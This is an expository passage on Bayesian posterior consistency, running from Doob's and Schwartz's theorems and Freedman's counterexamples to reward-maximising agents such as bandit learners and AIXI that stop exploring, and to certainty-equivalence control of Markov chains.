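Miller (2018), in *A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem*, states the result for independent observations that all come from the same distribution $P_\theta$, with a prior $\Pi$ over the parameter $\theta$. The observations and the parameters must lie in Borel subsets of complete separable metric spaces, which covers numbers, vectors and many spaces of functions. The probability $P_\theta(A)$ of any event $A$ must be a measurable function of $\theta$, so that the observer can average over it. The parameter must also be identifiable, so that different values of $\theta$ give different distributions. Then there is a set $\Theta_1$ with $\Pi(\Theta_1)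 = 1$ such that for every true value $\theta^*$ in $\Theta_1$ and every neighbourhood $B$ of $\theta^*$,

$$\Pi(B \mid o_{1:n}) \to 1 \quad \text{with } P_{\theta^*}\text{-probability one.}$$

The proof treats $\theta$ as a draw from the prior and the data as a draw from $P_\theta$. *Robust Control under Stationary Ambiguity* (2026) states the theorem in this form. Under the joint distribution of $\theta$ and the data, the posterior probability of any set $B$ is a bounded martingale, so it converges to the probability that the observer would give $B$ after seeing the infinite sequence.

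But the infinite sequence determines $\theta$. By the law of large numbers, the relative frequency of each event converges to its probability under $P_\theta$. The frequencies of a suitable countable collection of events determine $P_\theta$, and identifiability then determines $\theta$. So the limit is one if $\theta$ lies in $B$ and zero otherwise. Most of Miller's proof is the technical work of showing that the rule for recovering $\theta$ from the sequence is measurable.

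So far, convergence is known to have probability one when $\theta$ is drawn from the prior. This probability is the average, weighted by the prior, of the probabilities of convergence under each $P_\theta$. Since none of these exceeds one, their average can equal one only if those below one have total weight zero. Convergence therefore has probability one under $P_\theta$ for every $\theta$ outside a set of prior probability zero.

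Kleijn (2022), in *The frequentist theory of Bayesian statistics*, treats the distributions themselves as the hypotheses, so two parameter values with the same distribution count as one. The posterior then converges to the true distribution even if the parameter is not identifiable, although the observer never learns which of the equivalent parameter values produced it.

The theorem's main limitation is the exceptional set. In an extreme example that Miller reports from the theorem's critics, the prior puts all its probability on a single value. The theorem's conditions hold, but the posterior is wrong if the truth is any other value. With finitely many parameters and a prior density that is positive everywhere, convergence can fail only on a set of volume zero. Even then, the observer can't use the theorem to check whether a particular truth belongs to that set. If the hypotheses form an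 infinite-dimensional space, such as all distributions on the positive integers, there is no standard notion of volume, so the exceptional set is small only as measured by the prior.

### Schwartz's theorem

Schwartz's theorem gives conditions that one can check for a particular truth. *Asymptotic normality, concentration, and coverage of generalized posteriors* (2019) names this as its advantage over Doob's. The observations are again independent draws from one distribution $\mu$. Let $U$ be an open neighbourhood of $\mu$, and let $V$ contain all the hypotheses outside it. The posterior probability of $U$ goes to one with $\mu$-probability one under two conditions:

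- For every $\eta > 0$, the set $K_\eta$ of hypotheses $\nu$ with $\mathrm{KL}(\mu \,\|\, \nu) \le \eta$ has positive prior probability.
- There are statistical tests of $\mu$ against $V$ whose error probabilities go to zero, uniformly over all hypotheses in $V$.

To distinguish a fair coin from coins whose probability of heads is more than 0.1 away from one half, an observer can reject fairness when the frequency of heads differs from one half by more than 0.05. By Hoeffding's inequality, each kind of error has a probability of at most $2e^{-0.005n}$ after $n$ tosses, which is below one in ten thousand after 2000 tosses. If a uniform test exists, then one with exponentially small error probabilities also exists, because the observer can divide the data into blocks, run a fixed test on each block and take the majority result.

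The proof, as Kleijn gives it, writes the posterior probability of $V$ as a ratio:

$$\Pi(V \mid o_{1:n}) = \frac{\int_V R_n(\nu)\, d\Pi(\nu)}{\int R_n(\nu)\, d\Pi(\nu)}, \qquad R_n(\nu) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} \frac{\nu(o_t)}{\mu(o_t)}.$$

**The denominator is not too small.** By the law of large numbers, $\tfrac1n \ln R_n(\nu)$ converges to $-\mathrm{KL}(\mu \,\|\, \nu)$. So for any hypothesis $\nu$ in $K_\eta$ and any $\alpha > \eta$, the ratio $R_n(\nu)$ eventually exceeds $e^{-n\alpha}$. Fatou's lemma lets us integrate this bound over $K_\eta$, so in the limit the denominator is at least $e^{-n\alpha}\,\Pi(K_\eta)$.

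**The numerator is small when the test accepts the truth.** Multiplying by $R_n(\nu)$ turns an expectation under $\mu$ into an expectation under $\nu$. So the expected numerator, counting only the data on which the test accepts $\mu$, is at most the probability that the test accepts $\mu$ when a hypothesis in $V$ is true, averaged over the hypotheses in $V$. This average is at most $e^{-n\beta}$ for some $\beta > 0$.

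We can choose $\eta < \alpha < \beta$ because the first condition holds for every $\eta$. The ratio is then of order $e^{-n(\beta - \alpha)} / \Pi(K_\eta)$, which goes to zero as $n$ grows, however small the constant $\Pi(K_\eta)$ is. Markov's inequality and the Borel–Cantelli lemma turn this bound on expectations into convergence with probability one.

**The test rejects the truth only finitely often.** The probability that it does so at step $n$ is exponentially small. These probabilities have a finite sum, so the Borel–Cantelli lemma applies again.

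The neighbourhood $K_\eta$ also repairs the bound on prediction error. The mixture is at least $\Pi(K_\eta)$ times the average of the hypotheses in $K_\eta$, and Jensen's inequality then gives

$$\mathbb{E}_\mu\!\left[\ln \frac{\mu(o_{1:n})}{\xi(o_{1:n})}\right] \le n\eta + \ln\frac{1}{\Pi(K_\eta)}.$$

For the fair coin, the biases within 0.005 of one half have a prior probability of 0.01, and $\eta$ is about 0.00005. After 10,000 tosses the bound is $0.5 + 4.6 = 5.1$, and the actual value is about 3.9. Because $\eta$ can be as small as one likes, the average error per step goes to zero. An observer who wants good predictions on average needs only the condition on the prior, not tests.

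Tests always exist for neighbourhoods in the weak topology, where two distributions are close if they give nearly the same averages to finitely many bounded continuous functions. Total variation is more demanding, so the observer usually has to limit how rich the class of hypotheses is.

Schwartz's condition on the prior is sufficient but not necessary. In a simple case of one of Kleijn's examples, observations are drawn uniformly from an interval of length 1 with an unknown starting point. Two different such distributions always have infinite KL divergence, because each allows observations that the other excludes, so no prior with a density over the starting point can meet the condition. Yet the observer learns the starting point quickly, since every observation rules out some values. After $n$ observations, the values still possible form an interval with an average length of $2/(n+1)$.

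### Priors that mislead

Freedman (1963), in *On the Asymptotic Behavior of Bayes' Estimates in the Discrete Case*, proves that if there are only finitely many possible observations, the posterior converges to the truth exactly when the truth lies in the support of the prior, meaning that every open neighbourhood of the truth has positive prior probability. With infinitely many possible observations, this condition is no longer sufficient. Freedman shows that for any wrong distribution, there is a prior with the truth in its support whose posterior converges to that wrong distribution.

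In the best-known case, each observation is the number of tosses until a coin with a 1/4 chance of heads first lands heads. The observations follow a geometric distribution with parameter 1/4, but the posterior converges to the geometric distribution with parameter 3/4.

A simplified version shows how this can happen. Let the observer give probability one half to the wrong distribution, with parameter 3/4. The other half goes to truncated copies of the truth, where copy $m$ keeps the right proportions among integers up to $m$ and excludes everything larger. The copies converge to the truth as $m$ grows, so the truth is in the support of the prior. But the data eventually rule out every copy. After 1000 observations the largest integer seen is typically about 25, and only copies with $m$ at least that large survive. Suppose copy $m$ has a prior weight proportional to $e^{-e^m}$. The surviving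 copies then started with a total weight of roughly $e^{-7 \times 10^{10}}$. The likelihood of the wrong distribution is lower than that of the truth by a factor of only about $e^{2200}$, so the wrong distribution has nearly all the posterior weight, and the odds in its favor keep growing.

Schwartz's condition fails here because the KL divergence of the truth from each truncated copy is infinite. If the weights were proportional to $1/m^2$, the condition would still fail, but the posterior would concentrate on the copies not ruled out by the data and converge to the truth. It doesn't converge here because the observer starts with strong beliefs about large integers. Any finite sample leaves most integers unseen, so the observer's beliefs about them depend on the prior.

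Freedman's 1965 result about priors in general answers the objection that nobody would choose such a prior. A set is meagre if it is a countable union of nowhere dense sets, which are sets with gaps inside every open region. When observations are positive integers, the pairs of a truth and a prior for which the posterior converges to the truth form a meagre set. For all pairs outside some meagre set, the posterior never settles. Given any open set of distributions, there are sample sizes at which the posterior puts, on average over the data, nearly all its weight on that set.

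This does not contradict Doob, because a meagre set can have probability one. For example, the interval from 0 to 1 can be divided into a meagre set of length one and a set of length zero. Kleijn concludes that Freedman's result shows the need for a further condition on the choice of prior, not that Bayesian methods are unfit for such problems. Schwartz had already supplied such a condition.

Freedman also constructed priors under which the observer's beliefs converge to the true distribution, whatever it is. In the simplest, the observer imagines breaking a random fraction off a stick of length 1 as the probability of the integer 1, then a random fraction of what remains as the probability of 2, and so on, with the fractions independent. But *On Inconsistent Bayes Estimates in the Discrete Case* (Freedman and Diaconis, 1983) shows that convergence can fail if the observer mixes such a prior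 with a positive weight on one particular distribution.

Diaconis and Freedman (1986), in *On the Consistency of Bayes Estimates*, found that a prior a statistician had actually proposed can keep an estimate from converging to the truth. The observer estimates a location $\theta$ from measurements $X_i = \theta + \varepsilon_i$, where the errors $\varepsilon_i$ have an unknown symmetric distribution. The prior for $\theta$ is normal, and the prior for the error distribution is a symmetrized Dirichlet prior, which generates random distributions by stick-breaking, centred on the Cauchy distribution. For some true error distributions with three peaks, the estimate never settles. In large samples it is near some number $\gamma$ with probability about one half, and near $-\gamma$ otherwise, though the true location is 0. The mean or median of the measurements would converge to the truth.

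The reason is that the observer ends up treating the errors as if they were Cauchy. The posterior weight of a location $\theta$ is then roughly $e^{-nH(\theta)}$, where

$$H(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[\ln\big(1 + (X - \theta)^2\big)\big].$$

Suppose $X$ is 2 or $-2$ with equal probability. Then $H(0) = \ln 5 \approx 1.61$, but $H$ has its minimum of 1.39 at $\theta = \pm\sqrt3$. In a balanced sample of 100 measurements, a location of 1.73 is about five billion times as probable as the true location, 0. Small imbalances in the sample determine whether the estimate is near 1.73 or $-1.73$, so it keeps switching. Diaconis and Freedman smooth this two-valued distribution into a density to obtain their example.

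Critics replied that the true density was not really in the support of the prior, because a Dirichlet prior gives probability one to discrete distributions. Diaconis and Freedman answered that the prior gives positive probability to every open set of distributions. They added that it gives zero probability to each individual distribution, so one can always find, after the fact, some property that separates a troublesome true distribution from the distributions the prior favours.

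### When the observations depend on each other

Doob's argument has two parts. The first, that the posterior probability of any set is a martingale, holds for data of any kind. The second, that $\theta$ can be recovered from the infinite sequence of observations, used the law of large numbers and needs a separate proof for dependent or changing data. *Remarks on consistency of posterior distributions* (2008) links the theorem for independent observations with changing distributions to a recovery condition of this sort and gives an example in which the theorem fails.

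Suppose the drifting coin lands heads at toss $t$ with probability $\tfrac12 + c/(t+1)$, and the observer has a uniform prior for $c$ between 0 and $\tfrac12$. By Kakutani's criterion, even infinitely many tosses cannot conclusively distinguish two values of $c$, so the posterior converges to a distribution that is still spread out. But the same events have probability zero under every value of $c$, so by Blackwell and Dubins's theorem the observer's forecasts of the whole future merge with the truth. If the coin instead has a fixed unknown bias, the observer learns the bias, but its forecasts of the whole future never merge with the truth.

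Schwartz's proof also carries over if the average log likelihood ratio still converges and suitable tests exist. Kleijn (2016), in *On the frequentist validity of Bayesian limits*, replaces the KL condition with a weaker one that also covers Markov chains and other dependent data. The weaker condition requires that events that become improbable fast enough under an average of the hypotheses near the truth also become improbable under the truth itself.

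Stationary dependence causes little difficulty when there are finitely many parameters. In *Stochastic Optimal Control with Side Information and Bayesian Learning*, a controller faces random quantities whose distribution depends on an observable context, such as the season. The context follows a Markov chain with known transition probabilities, and the controller has to learn the distribution of the random quantity in each context. For example, a shop decides how much stock to order and then sees the demand. Its orders affect its stock and costs but not demand, so it gets the same data whatever it orders.

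The proof requires a compact set of parameters, a prior density bounded away from zero, and a context chain that can reach every context from every other and does not cycle with a fixed period. Regularity conditions on the densities ensure that the average log likelihood converges uniformly over all parameters. The posterior density then shrinks exponentially fast outside any neighbourhood of the best-fitting parameters. If the model is correct and identifiable, the posterior converges to the true parameter with probability one, whatever that parameter is.

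The controller's estimate of the best achievable cost converges too. With a discount factor $\gamma$, the error in this estimate is at most $1/(1-\gamma)$ times the error from using the wrong distribution for a single step, which goes to zero as the posterior converges. The controller has no reason to experiment, because every order gives it the same information about demand. If the shop saw only its sales, it would never observe demand beyond its stock, and the controller could learn more by ordering more.

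### Whose probability is "probability one"?

Doob's theorem leaves out a set of truths that has prior probability zero, and how much this set matters depends on what the prior represents. Freedman remarks that the result is completely satisfactory if the parameter really is drawn at random from a distribution the observer knows. If the truth is fixed and the prior is only a convenient tool, the observer needs to know for which truths the method fails.

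Diaconis and Freedman distinguish classical Bayesians such as Laplace, who believed in a true parameter and used the prior to express opinions about it, from subjectivists such as de Finetti, who recognise only degrees of belief. For a subjectivist, there is no truth to which the posterior could converge. Diaconis and Freedman show that consistency still means something to a subjectivist. Under mild continuity conditions, an observer's posterior converges to the true parameter, whatever its value, if and only if every other Bayesian, whatever their prior, is certain that their forecasts and the observer's will come to agree. This agreement is in the weak sense, which does not cover every event in the infinite future.

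A Bayesian with countably additive probabilities must be certain of converging to the truth about any hypothesis that the infinite sequence of data would settle. In *Bayesian Orgulity* (2013), the philosopher Gordon Belot argues that this certainty is arrogant, because there is a reasonable sense in which failure to converge is typical.

Suppose a machine prints zeros and ones, and let $H$ be the hypothesis that it prints only zeros from some point on. An observer gives probability one half to $H$ and one half to fair coin flips. Within $H$, the chance that the last 1 comes at step $k$ is $2^{-(k+1)}$, with $k = 0$ if there is none, and given $k$, all strings of $k$ digits that end in 1 are equally likely to come first. Now let the ones come at steps 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on, with zeros in between. $H$ is false, since the ones never stop. But each run of zeros is long enough to raise the observer's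 probability for $H$ above one half, and the next 1 lowers it below one half again, so the probability keeps crossing one half forever.

The observer assigns total probability zero to the set of sequences that cause such wavering, including this one. Belot measures the size of that set topologically instead. A requirement on infinite sequences is open and dense if every finite beginning has some finite continuation that guarantees it. A property is typical if it follows from countably many such requirements, which means that the sequences without it form a meagre set. For every $n$, "the probability of $H$ rises above one half at some time after step $n$" is such a requirement, and so is the requirement that it falls below one half after step $n$. A typical sequence therefore makes the observer waver forever. The same holds for any observer who is open-minded in Belot's sense, which means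 that any finite data could be followed by data that raise the observer's probability of $H$ above one half, and also by data that lower it below one half.

Simon Huttegger (2015) replied that we should read the convergence theorem as an idealised statement about long but finite sequences. For any tolerance, the observer is highly confident that enough observations will bring its beliefs that close to the truth about a finite approximation of the hypothesis. This moderate claim allows for failure at every finite stage.

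Jessi Cisewski, Joseph Kadane and colleagues (2018) argued against the topological standard. In a sequence of zeros and ones that is typical by that standard, the frequency of ones never settles but comes arbitrarily close to 0 and to 1 again and again. An observer who based beliefs on typicality would have to be certain beforehand that frequencies do not converge, which is an extreme opinion and a poor model of modesty.

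Adam Elga (2016) accepted that humility should be permissible and instead gave up countable additivity, the rule that the probability of a union of countably many disjoint events is the sum of their probabilities. Doob's and Lévy's theorems need this rule, but de Finetti denied that rationality requires it. Elga showed that a Bayesian whose probabilities are only finitely additive can doubt that their opinions will converge to the truth.

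Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart (2019) argue that Cisewski and colleagues answer a stronger claim than Belot's. They read Belot as objecting that Bayesianism forbids doubt about convergence, which a theory of rationality should at least permit, and not as asking observers to give typical sets a high probability. They extend Elga's reply to meet this objection. Their answer seems the most direct, but it allows the observer to be humble by giving up the theorem that Belot objected to, so convergence with probability one is no longer guaranteed.

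Few of these objections apply to an observer with a countable list of hypotheses. If the truth has positive weight, convergence has probability one under the truth, so there is no exceptional set of hypotheses as in Doob's theorem, and Freedman's counterexamples cannot arise. Belot's typical sequences still exist, but every hypothesis on the list gives the wavering sequences probability zero. They matter only if the truth is not on the list, so here the objection is to the M-closed assumption that it is. Assuming only finite additivity would weaken the result, since "with probability one" concerns infinite sequences. But the bound $\ln(1/w(\mu))$ on the total error holds at every finite step and needs only finite sums, so the one-step forecasts would still converge in mean.

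### Hypotheses that arrive later

If the truth may be missing from the list, the observer might add it when somebody thinks of it. Sylvia Wenmackers and Jan-Willem Romeijn (2016) call such an observer an open-minded Bayesian, in a different sense from Belot's. The observer starts with a few explicit hypotheses and, in some versions, a "catch-all" that stands for everything not yet formulated. In the "silent" version, the observer says nothing about the catch-all. The observer chooses a weight $p$ for a new hypothesis and multiplies the weights of the old ones by $1-p$.

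Sterkenburg and de Heide (2021), in *Bayesian learning*, prove that none of the proposed versions of this observer is guaranteed to converge to the truth, even once the truth has joined the list. Convergence can fail when new hypotheses that fit the past too well keep arriving. Suppose the true hypothesis, that the coin is fair, is on the list. Before each toss, somebody proposes a new hypothesis, that the coin was certain to land as it has so far and will land heads from now on. Any tails refutes all the hypotheses proposed this way so far, but another arrives before the next toss. If the observer gives each newcomer a weight of one half, the forecast probability of heads is always at least 0.75.

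Sterkenburg and de Heide's remedy is to give a new hypothesis no credit for old data. The observer treats it as though it had given the past observations the same probabilities that the observer gave them. Its prior weight must come out of the part reserved for the catch-all, so the total prior weight of all the hypotheses that ever arrive is limited. With these rules, the true hypothesis keeps a fixed share from the moment it arrives, and later arrivals can't dilute it without limit. The observer's forecasts for any fixed number of future steps then converge to the true probabilities with probability one, however many wrong hypotheses arrive afterwards.

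## A reward-maximising agent that stops experimenting

An agent that seeks reward has a reason to learn about its environment, because learning helps it choose better actions. But the agent also has to give up reward to experiment, and at some point it may expect further experiments to lose more reward than they gain. If it then stops, it never gets the evidence that would have corrected its remaining errors. This can happen even if the agent considers only two candidate environments and gives the true one a prior weight of one half.

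### A bandit with two arms

Arm A of a two-armed bandit always gives a reward of 0.5. Arm B gives a reward of 1 with probability $\theta$ and otherwise 0, where $\theta$ is either 0.7 or 0.3. The agent assigns each value of $\theta$ a weight of 0.5 and maximises discounted value with $\gamma = 0.9$.

Each success of B multiplies the odds of 0.7 against 0.3 by 7/3, and each failure multiplies them by 3/7. After three straight failures the odds are $(3/7)^3 \approx 0.079$, so the weight $p$ of 0.7 is about 0.073. Suppose one more pull of B would reveal $\theta$ for certain, so that the agent could then play the better arm forever. The value of that pull and everything after it would be

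$$0.1\,(0.3 + 0.4p) + 0.9\,(0.5 + 0.2p) = 0.48 + 0.22p \approx 0.496.$$

Arm A is worth 0.5, so the agent should quit B. A real pull reveals less than this imaginary one, so it is worth even less. Arm A always pays the same, so playing it doesn't change the agent's beliefs, and the agent has the same reason to avoid B at every later step. If the true $\theta$ is 0.7, the probability of three straight failures is $0.3^3 = 0.027$. The agent abandons the better arm forever with at least that probability.

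The exact probability is larger. The posterior depends only on the difference between the numbers of successes and failures, and the agent's optimal policy is to quit B as soon as failures lead by two. At that point $p = 9/58 \approx 0.155$, and one more pull of B followed by the best possible play is worth only 0.490. If $\theta = 0.7$, failures eventually lead by two with probability $(3/7)^2 \approx 0.184$, and the agent's forecast for B then stays at 0.36 forever, about half the true value.

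If $\theta = 0.3$, failures eventually outnumber successes by two with probability one. The agent then settles on the correct arm but keeps assigning the false hypothesis a weight of 0.155. It learns $\theta$ only if it never stops experimenting, which has a prior probability of 0.41. Its predictions for the arm it plays become accurate in every case, as the on-policy theorems guarantee.

A more patient agent experiments for longer. With $\gamma = 0.99$, it quits when failures outnumber successes by four, and it abandons a good arm B with probability 0.034. With $\gamma = 0.999$, it quits when they outnumber successes by seven, and the probability falls to 0.0027. The probability is positive for every $\gamma < 1$, because a long enough run of failures brings $p$ below $(1-\gamma)/(2-\gamma)$. Below that threshold, even learning $\theta$ exactly would not make up for the reward the agent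 expects to lose by pulling B.

### Which beliefs can be permanent

Economists studied this problem in pricing. A seller who doesn't know the demand for a product can learn about a price only by charging it. Rothschild (1974), in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, showed that this is often a bandit problem, and that a seller who chooses optimally from a finite set of prices may never learn the demand. If A and B above are two prices and B is the better one to charge, about 18 percent of a large group of sellers with the same prior will settle on A.

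Easley and Kiefer (1988), in *Controlling a Stochastic Process with Unknown Parameters*, treat the general problem of an agent that discounts future reward and controls a process with unknown parameters. They prove that under general conditions the agent's beliefs converge, though the limit need not be concentrated on the true parameter. Battigalli, Francetich and colleagues (2017), in *Learning and Self-confirming Long-Run Biases*, restate the result for independent observations and describe the limit. With probability one, beliefs and actions converge to a pair with two properties:

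- All the models that keep any weight make the same predictions as the truth about the limit action.
- The limit action gives the highest expected reward for a single period, given the limit belief.

Beliefs converge by the martingale argument behind Doob's theorem. Once they have converged, the limit action can no longer be informative, which proves the first property. For the second, suppose another action had a higher expected immediate reward. It would also give the agent at least as much information, which the agent could ignore. That action would then be better overall, so the limit action could not be optimal.

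The agent therefore learns the true parameter if, whenever it is still in doubt, every action with the highest immediate expected reward can distinguish the remaining models. The shop that sees all demand whatever it orders meets this condition. The bandit fails it because arm A is uninformative but has the higher immediate expected reward whenever $p < 0.5$.

Battigalli and colleagues describe an urn problem in which learning is complete even though one action is uninformative. The agent knows that a third of the balls are black and that the rest are green or yellow in unknown proportions. At each step it bets on a colour and finds out only whether it has won. The agent learns nothing about the proportions from a bet on black. But green and yellow together make up two thirds of the balls, so the agent must expect at least one of them to win at least a third of the time. If it expects exactly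 a third for both, a bet on green has the same immediate value as a bet on black and is also informative. So an agent that cares at all about the future keeps betting on green or yellow until it has learned the proportions.

That argument assumes the agent maximises expected reward. Battigalli and colleagues also consider agents averse to ambiguity, which prefer known odds to unknown ones. Such an agent may keep betting on black, a situation they call a "certainty trap".

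A sufficiently patient agent can escape any particular trap in which knowing the truth could raise its reward. At a weight of 0.155, for example, the bandit agent quits if $\gamma = 0.9$ but continues if $\gamma = 0.99$. Patience does not rule out all traps, because arm A remains available and the weight of 0.7 can fall further. This is consistent with Easley and Kiefer's finding that complete learning is optimal in some problems and not in others.

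### Experiments that shrink

In the bandit, every experiment reduces expected reward by at least a certain amount, and the agent eventually stops experimenting to avoid that loss. With a continuous range of actions, an agent can also experiment forever without learning the truth, because its experiments become less and less informative.

Suppose one customer comes each day and buys at price $x$ with probability $0.5 - b(x-1)$, where $b$ is 0.6 or 0.4. The two demand curves cross at a price of 1, so charging that price reveals nothing about $b$. If the seller thinks both values are equally likely, 1 is also the price with the highest expected revenue. A seller that cares only about today's revenue therefore keeps charging 1. Loertscher and McLennan (2020), in *Some People Never Learn, Rationally*, call a belief like this seller's critical.

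A seller that starts near the critical belief can converge to it. If the weight on 0.6 is slightly above one half, the best price is slightly below 1, and each customer provides a little information. Each observation multiplies the weight's distance from one half by about 1.02 or 0.98, with nearly equal chance. The average distance stays the same, but one step up and one step down together leave 0.9996 of the original distance, so the distance shrinks over a long run. With positive probability, the weight converges to one half and the price to 1. The seller varies the price every day, but the variations shrink so fast that they provide only a finite amount of information in total, as with the drifting coin.

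Loertscher and McLennan prove that such traps also exist for agents that value the future, if the discount factor is small enough. Their theorem covers problems with several possible parameters, where beliefs can approach the critical belief from many directions. They test for a trap by checking whether the expected logarithm of the belief's distance from the critical belief falls at each step. If the discount factor is close to 1, a nearly uninformative action is generally not optimal. A patient seller would jump from a price clearly below 1 to one clearly above it.

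### AIXI stops exploring

Hutter proposed the agent AIXI in 2000. It gives positive weight to every computable environment, as Solomonoff's prior does for sequences, and takes the actions with the highest expected discounted reward under the resulting mixture. Lattimore and Hutter report in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* that Hutter had conjectured that AIXI would come to act optimally, on average over time, in every computable environment.

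Orseau (2013), in *Asymptotic non-learnability of universal agents with computable horizon functions*, proved that it does not, and *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* gives a compact version of the proof. Let the environment $\mu$ be a machine whose left lever always gives a reward of 0.5. Pulling the right lever at step $t$ jams the machine, which then gives no reward until only a fraction $1/t$ of the agent's discounted future remains. For $\gamma = 0.9$ and $t = 1000$, that takes 66 steps. The machine then returns to its starting state.

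Suppose AIXI is in $\mu$ and pulls the right lever infinitely often. Whenever it is about to do so, the true value of its policy is at most $1/t$. By on-policy convergence, its own estimate of that value must then also approach zero. But $\mu$ is deterministic and has predicted every observation correctly, so its weight has never fallen below $w(\mu)$. In $\mu$, the agent could earn 0.5 per step by always pulling left. Its best policy under the mixture must therefore have an estimated value of at least

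$$V^*_\xi(h_{<t}) \;\ge\; w(\mu \mid h_{<t})\, V^*_\mu(h_{<t}) \;\ge\; \tfrac12\, w(\mu).$$

This number is fixed and positive, so the estimate can't approach zero. The contradiction means there is a step $t_0$ after which AIXI never pulls the right lever.

Let $\nu$ be an environment that is identical to $\mu$ up to step $t_0$, after which the right lever always gives a reward of 1. Since $\nu$ is computable, it also has positive weight. In $\nu$, AIXI sees what it would have seen in $\mu$ and acts the same, so it gets 0.5 per step forever when it could get 1. The ratio of the weights of $\mu$ and $\nu$ stays at its prior value. Since $\mu$ never loses weight, AIXI's forecast for the right lever is always wrong by at least $w(\mu)$.

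Orseau calls this the "good enough effect". The proof holds for any positive prior weights, so a better prior would not help. It relies on the model class being large enough to include environments that change after the agent stops experimenting.

Some of the difficulty also affects agents that are not Bayesian. Lattimore and Hutter prove that, for any computable discount function, no deterministic policy converges to optimal behaviour in every deterministic computable environment. A policy that stops exploring misses later changes, while one that continues keeps losing reward by exploring. For geometric discounting, however, they construct an incomputable agent whose shortfall, averaged over time, goes to zero, which is a weaker standard that AIXI still fails to meet. Their agent explores forever, but less and less often.

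### Dogmatic priors

Orseau's result holds for every prior but requires an environment that changes at a bad time for the agent. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that AIXI can fail even in an ordinary bandit if its prior is suitably bad.

They start with any computable policy $\pi$, however foolish, and any mixture $\xi$ over the computable environments. Let $\rho$ be a copy of $\xi$ that gives the same probabilities as long as the agent follows $\pi$ but pays zero forever after the first deviation. In the version of the proof in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, the agent uses the mixture

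$$\xi' = \varepsilon\, \xi + (1-\varepsilon)\,\rho,$$

which still gives every computable environment positive weight. While the agent follows $\pi$, the two parts predict the same observations, so their weights stay at $\varepsilon$ and $1-\varepsilon$. If the agent deviates, it expects zero from $\rho$ and at most 1 from $\xi$, so the value of deviating is at most $\varepsilon$. Following $\pi$ has the same value under $\xi'$ as under $\xi$. As long as this value exceeds $\varepsilon$, the only optimal action is the one that $\pi$ prescribes.

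The agent therefore never tests its belief that deviation is disastrous. Leike and Hutter call the prior dogmatic because it can make the agent stick to any policy that yields some reward. In a bandit, it can keep the agent on any arm with a nonzero expected reward. In a task that gives a reward of 1 for each correctly predicted bit, it can keep the agent on a policy that gets only every third bit right, which is worse than guessing at random.

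The same prior would do little harm to a passive observer. Since $\xi' \ge \varepsilon\,\xi$, the bound on the observer's total prediction error rises by at most $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$, or 4.6 for $\varepsilon = 0.01$. Regardless of its beliefs, the observer receives the data that correct a bad prior, whereas the agent's prior determines its actions, which can prevent it from seeing that data.

Dogmatic priors are also hard to exclude by a general rule. Requiring the chosen universal computer to run a standard one's programs with only a short translator does not exclude them, because the computer that generates the dogmatic prior needs at most $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ extra bits, rounded up, to run those programs. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$ that is seven bits. Translation in the other direction requires a description of $\pi$, which is also short if the policy is simple. Leike and Hutter regard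 such computers as unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one.

The dogmatic prior is ineffective in some circumstances. If AIXI cares only about the next reward, later punishment does not matter to it, and it succeeds at sequence prediction. The prior also fails in ergodic Markov decision processes with finitely many states, if the agent's effective horizon grows without limit. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* explains that exploring such an environment from scratch takes a fixed number of steps, which becomes a negligible part of a growing horizon. This exception does not apply to geometric discounting, which has a constant horizon.

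### Is stopping a mistake?

A Bayesian can reply that none of these agents makes an error. When the bandit agent quits, it considers 0.3 more than five times as probable as 0.7, and one more pull would lower its expected value from 0.5 to 0.490. An outsider who knows that $\theta = 0.7$ can see that the agent should continue, but the agent doesn't know this. The agent also knew from the start that, by its own prior, it had a 59 percent chance of never learning $\theta$ and a 9 percent chance of abandoning the better arm, so Belot's charge that Bayesians must be certain of reaching the truth does not apply to it.

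This defence is sound, but its strength depends on the prior. Leike and Hutter prove that every computable policy, including one that does nothing, comes within any chosen $\varepsilon$ of the best possible value under some prior over all computable environments. For an agent with a finite lifetime, they construct a prior under which all policies have equal value. This prior in effect scrambles the labels of the actions with a new random key at each step, so no action looks better than another. Showing that a policy is optimal under the agent's own prior therefore does very little to defend it, unless there is some independent reason to accept that prior.

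Discounting also means that an agent can keep experimenting after the optimal policy would stop and lose very little value, as judged at the start. Suppose the bandit agent plays optimally for 66 steps and then pulls B at ever rarer steps forever, whatever it believes. It learns $\theta$ with probability one. Since this policy agrees with the optimal one for the first 66 steps, their values at the start differ by at most $0.9^{66}$, which is less than 0.001. At each later experiment, though, the agent acts against its current estimate of what is best. Meulemans and colleagues note that adding exploration to AIXI, for instance by Thompson sampling, alleviates its failures. Such an agent is no longer strictly Bayes-optimal.

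## A controlled Markov chain with unknown transition probabilities

The agents in the previous section weighed the value of information and sometimes stopped seeking it. In the 1970s, control theorists studied a simpler agent, the controller, that ignores the value of information. It acts in a Markov decision process with finitely many states. The controller always knows the current state but not the transition probabilities $p(s' \mid s, a)$, the chance that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. It has a finite list of candidates for the whole table of these probabilities, one of which is true.

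At each step the controller finds the maximum likelihood estimate, which is the candidate that gives the history so far the highest probability, and takes the action that would be optimal if that estimate were true. Control theorists call this rule certainty equivalence, and Mandl (1974), in *Estimation and control in Markov chains*, analysed it for finite chains. If all candidates start with the same prior weight, the maximum likelihood estimate also has the largest posterior weight, so the controller learns as a Bayesian would but ignores all the other candidates when it acts. Mete, Sheikh and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic World Models*, point out that some current reinforcement learning systems work in much the same way. These systems fit a model to real data and then train the policy only on trajectories simulated with the model.

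### When acting on the estimate is enough

Mandl proved that the estimate converges to the truth if the candidates meet an identifiability condition. Mete and colleagues state a strong form of the condition, which requires any two candidates to have different transition probabilities for every action in every state. Mandl and Hübner (1985), in *Transient phenomena and self-optimizing control of Markov chains*, use a weaker form, which requires that under every stationary policy, any two candidates have different transition probabilities in at least one state. A stationary policy always takes the same action in the same state.

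The weaker form amounts to requiring, for each pair of candidates, at least one state in which every action tells them apart. Otherwise, one could pick in each state an action on which the two candidates agree, and these choices would form a policy under which they don't differ. Mandl and Hübner also assume that the chain keeps returning to every state under any stationary policy. The controller therefore can't avoid the state that separates the candidates, and every action it takes there adds evidence. As a result, their estimate converges with probability one under any control, even if the true parameter is still drifting toward its final value while the controller treats it as constant.

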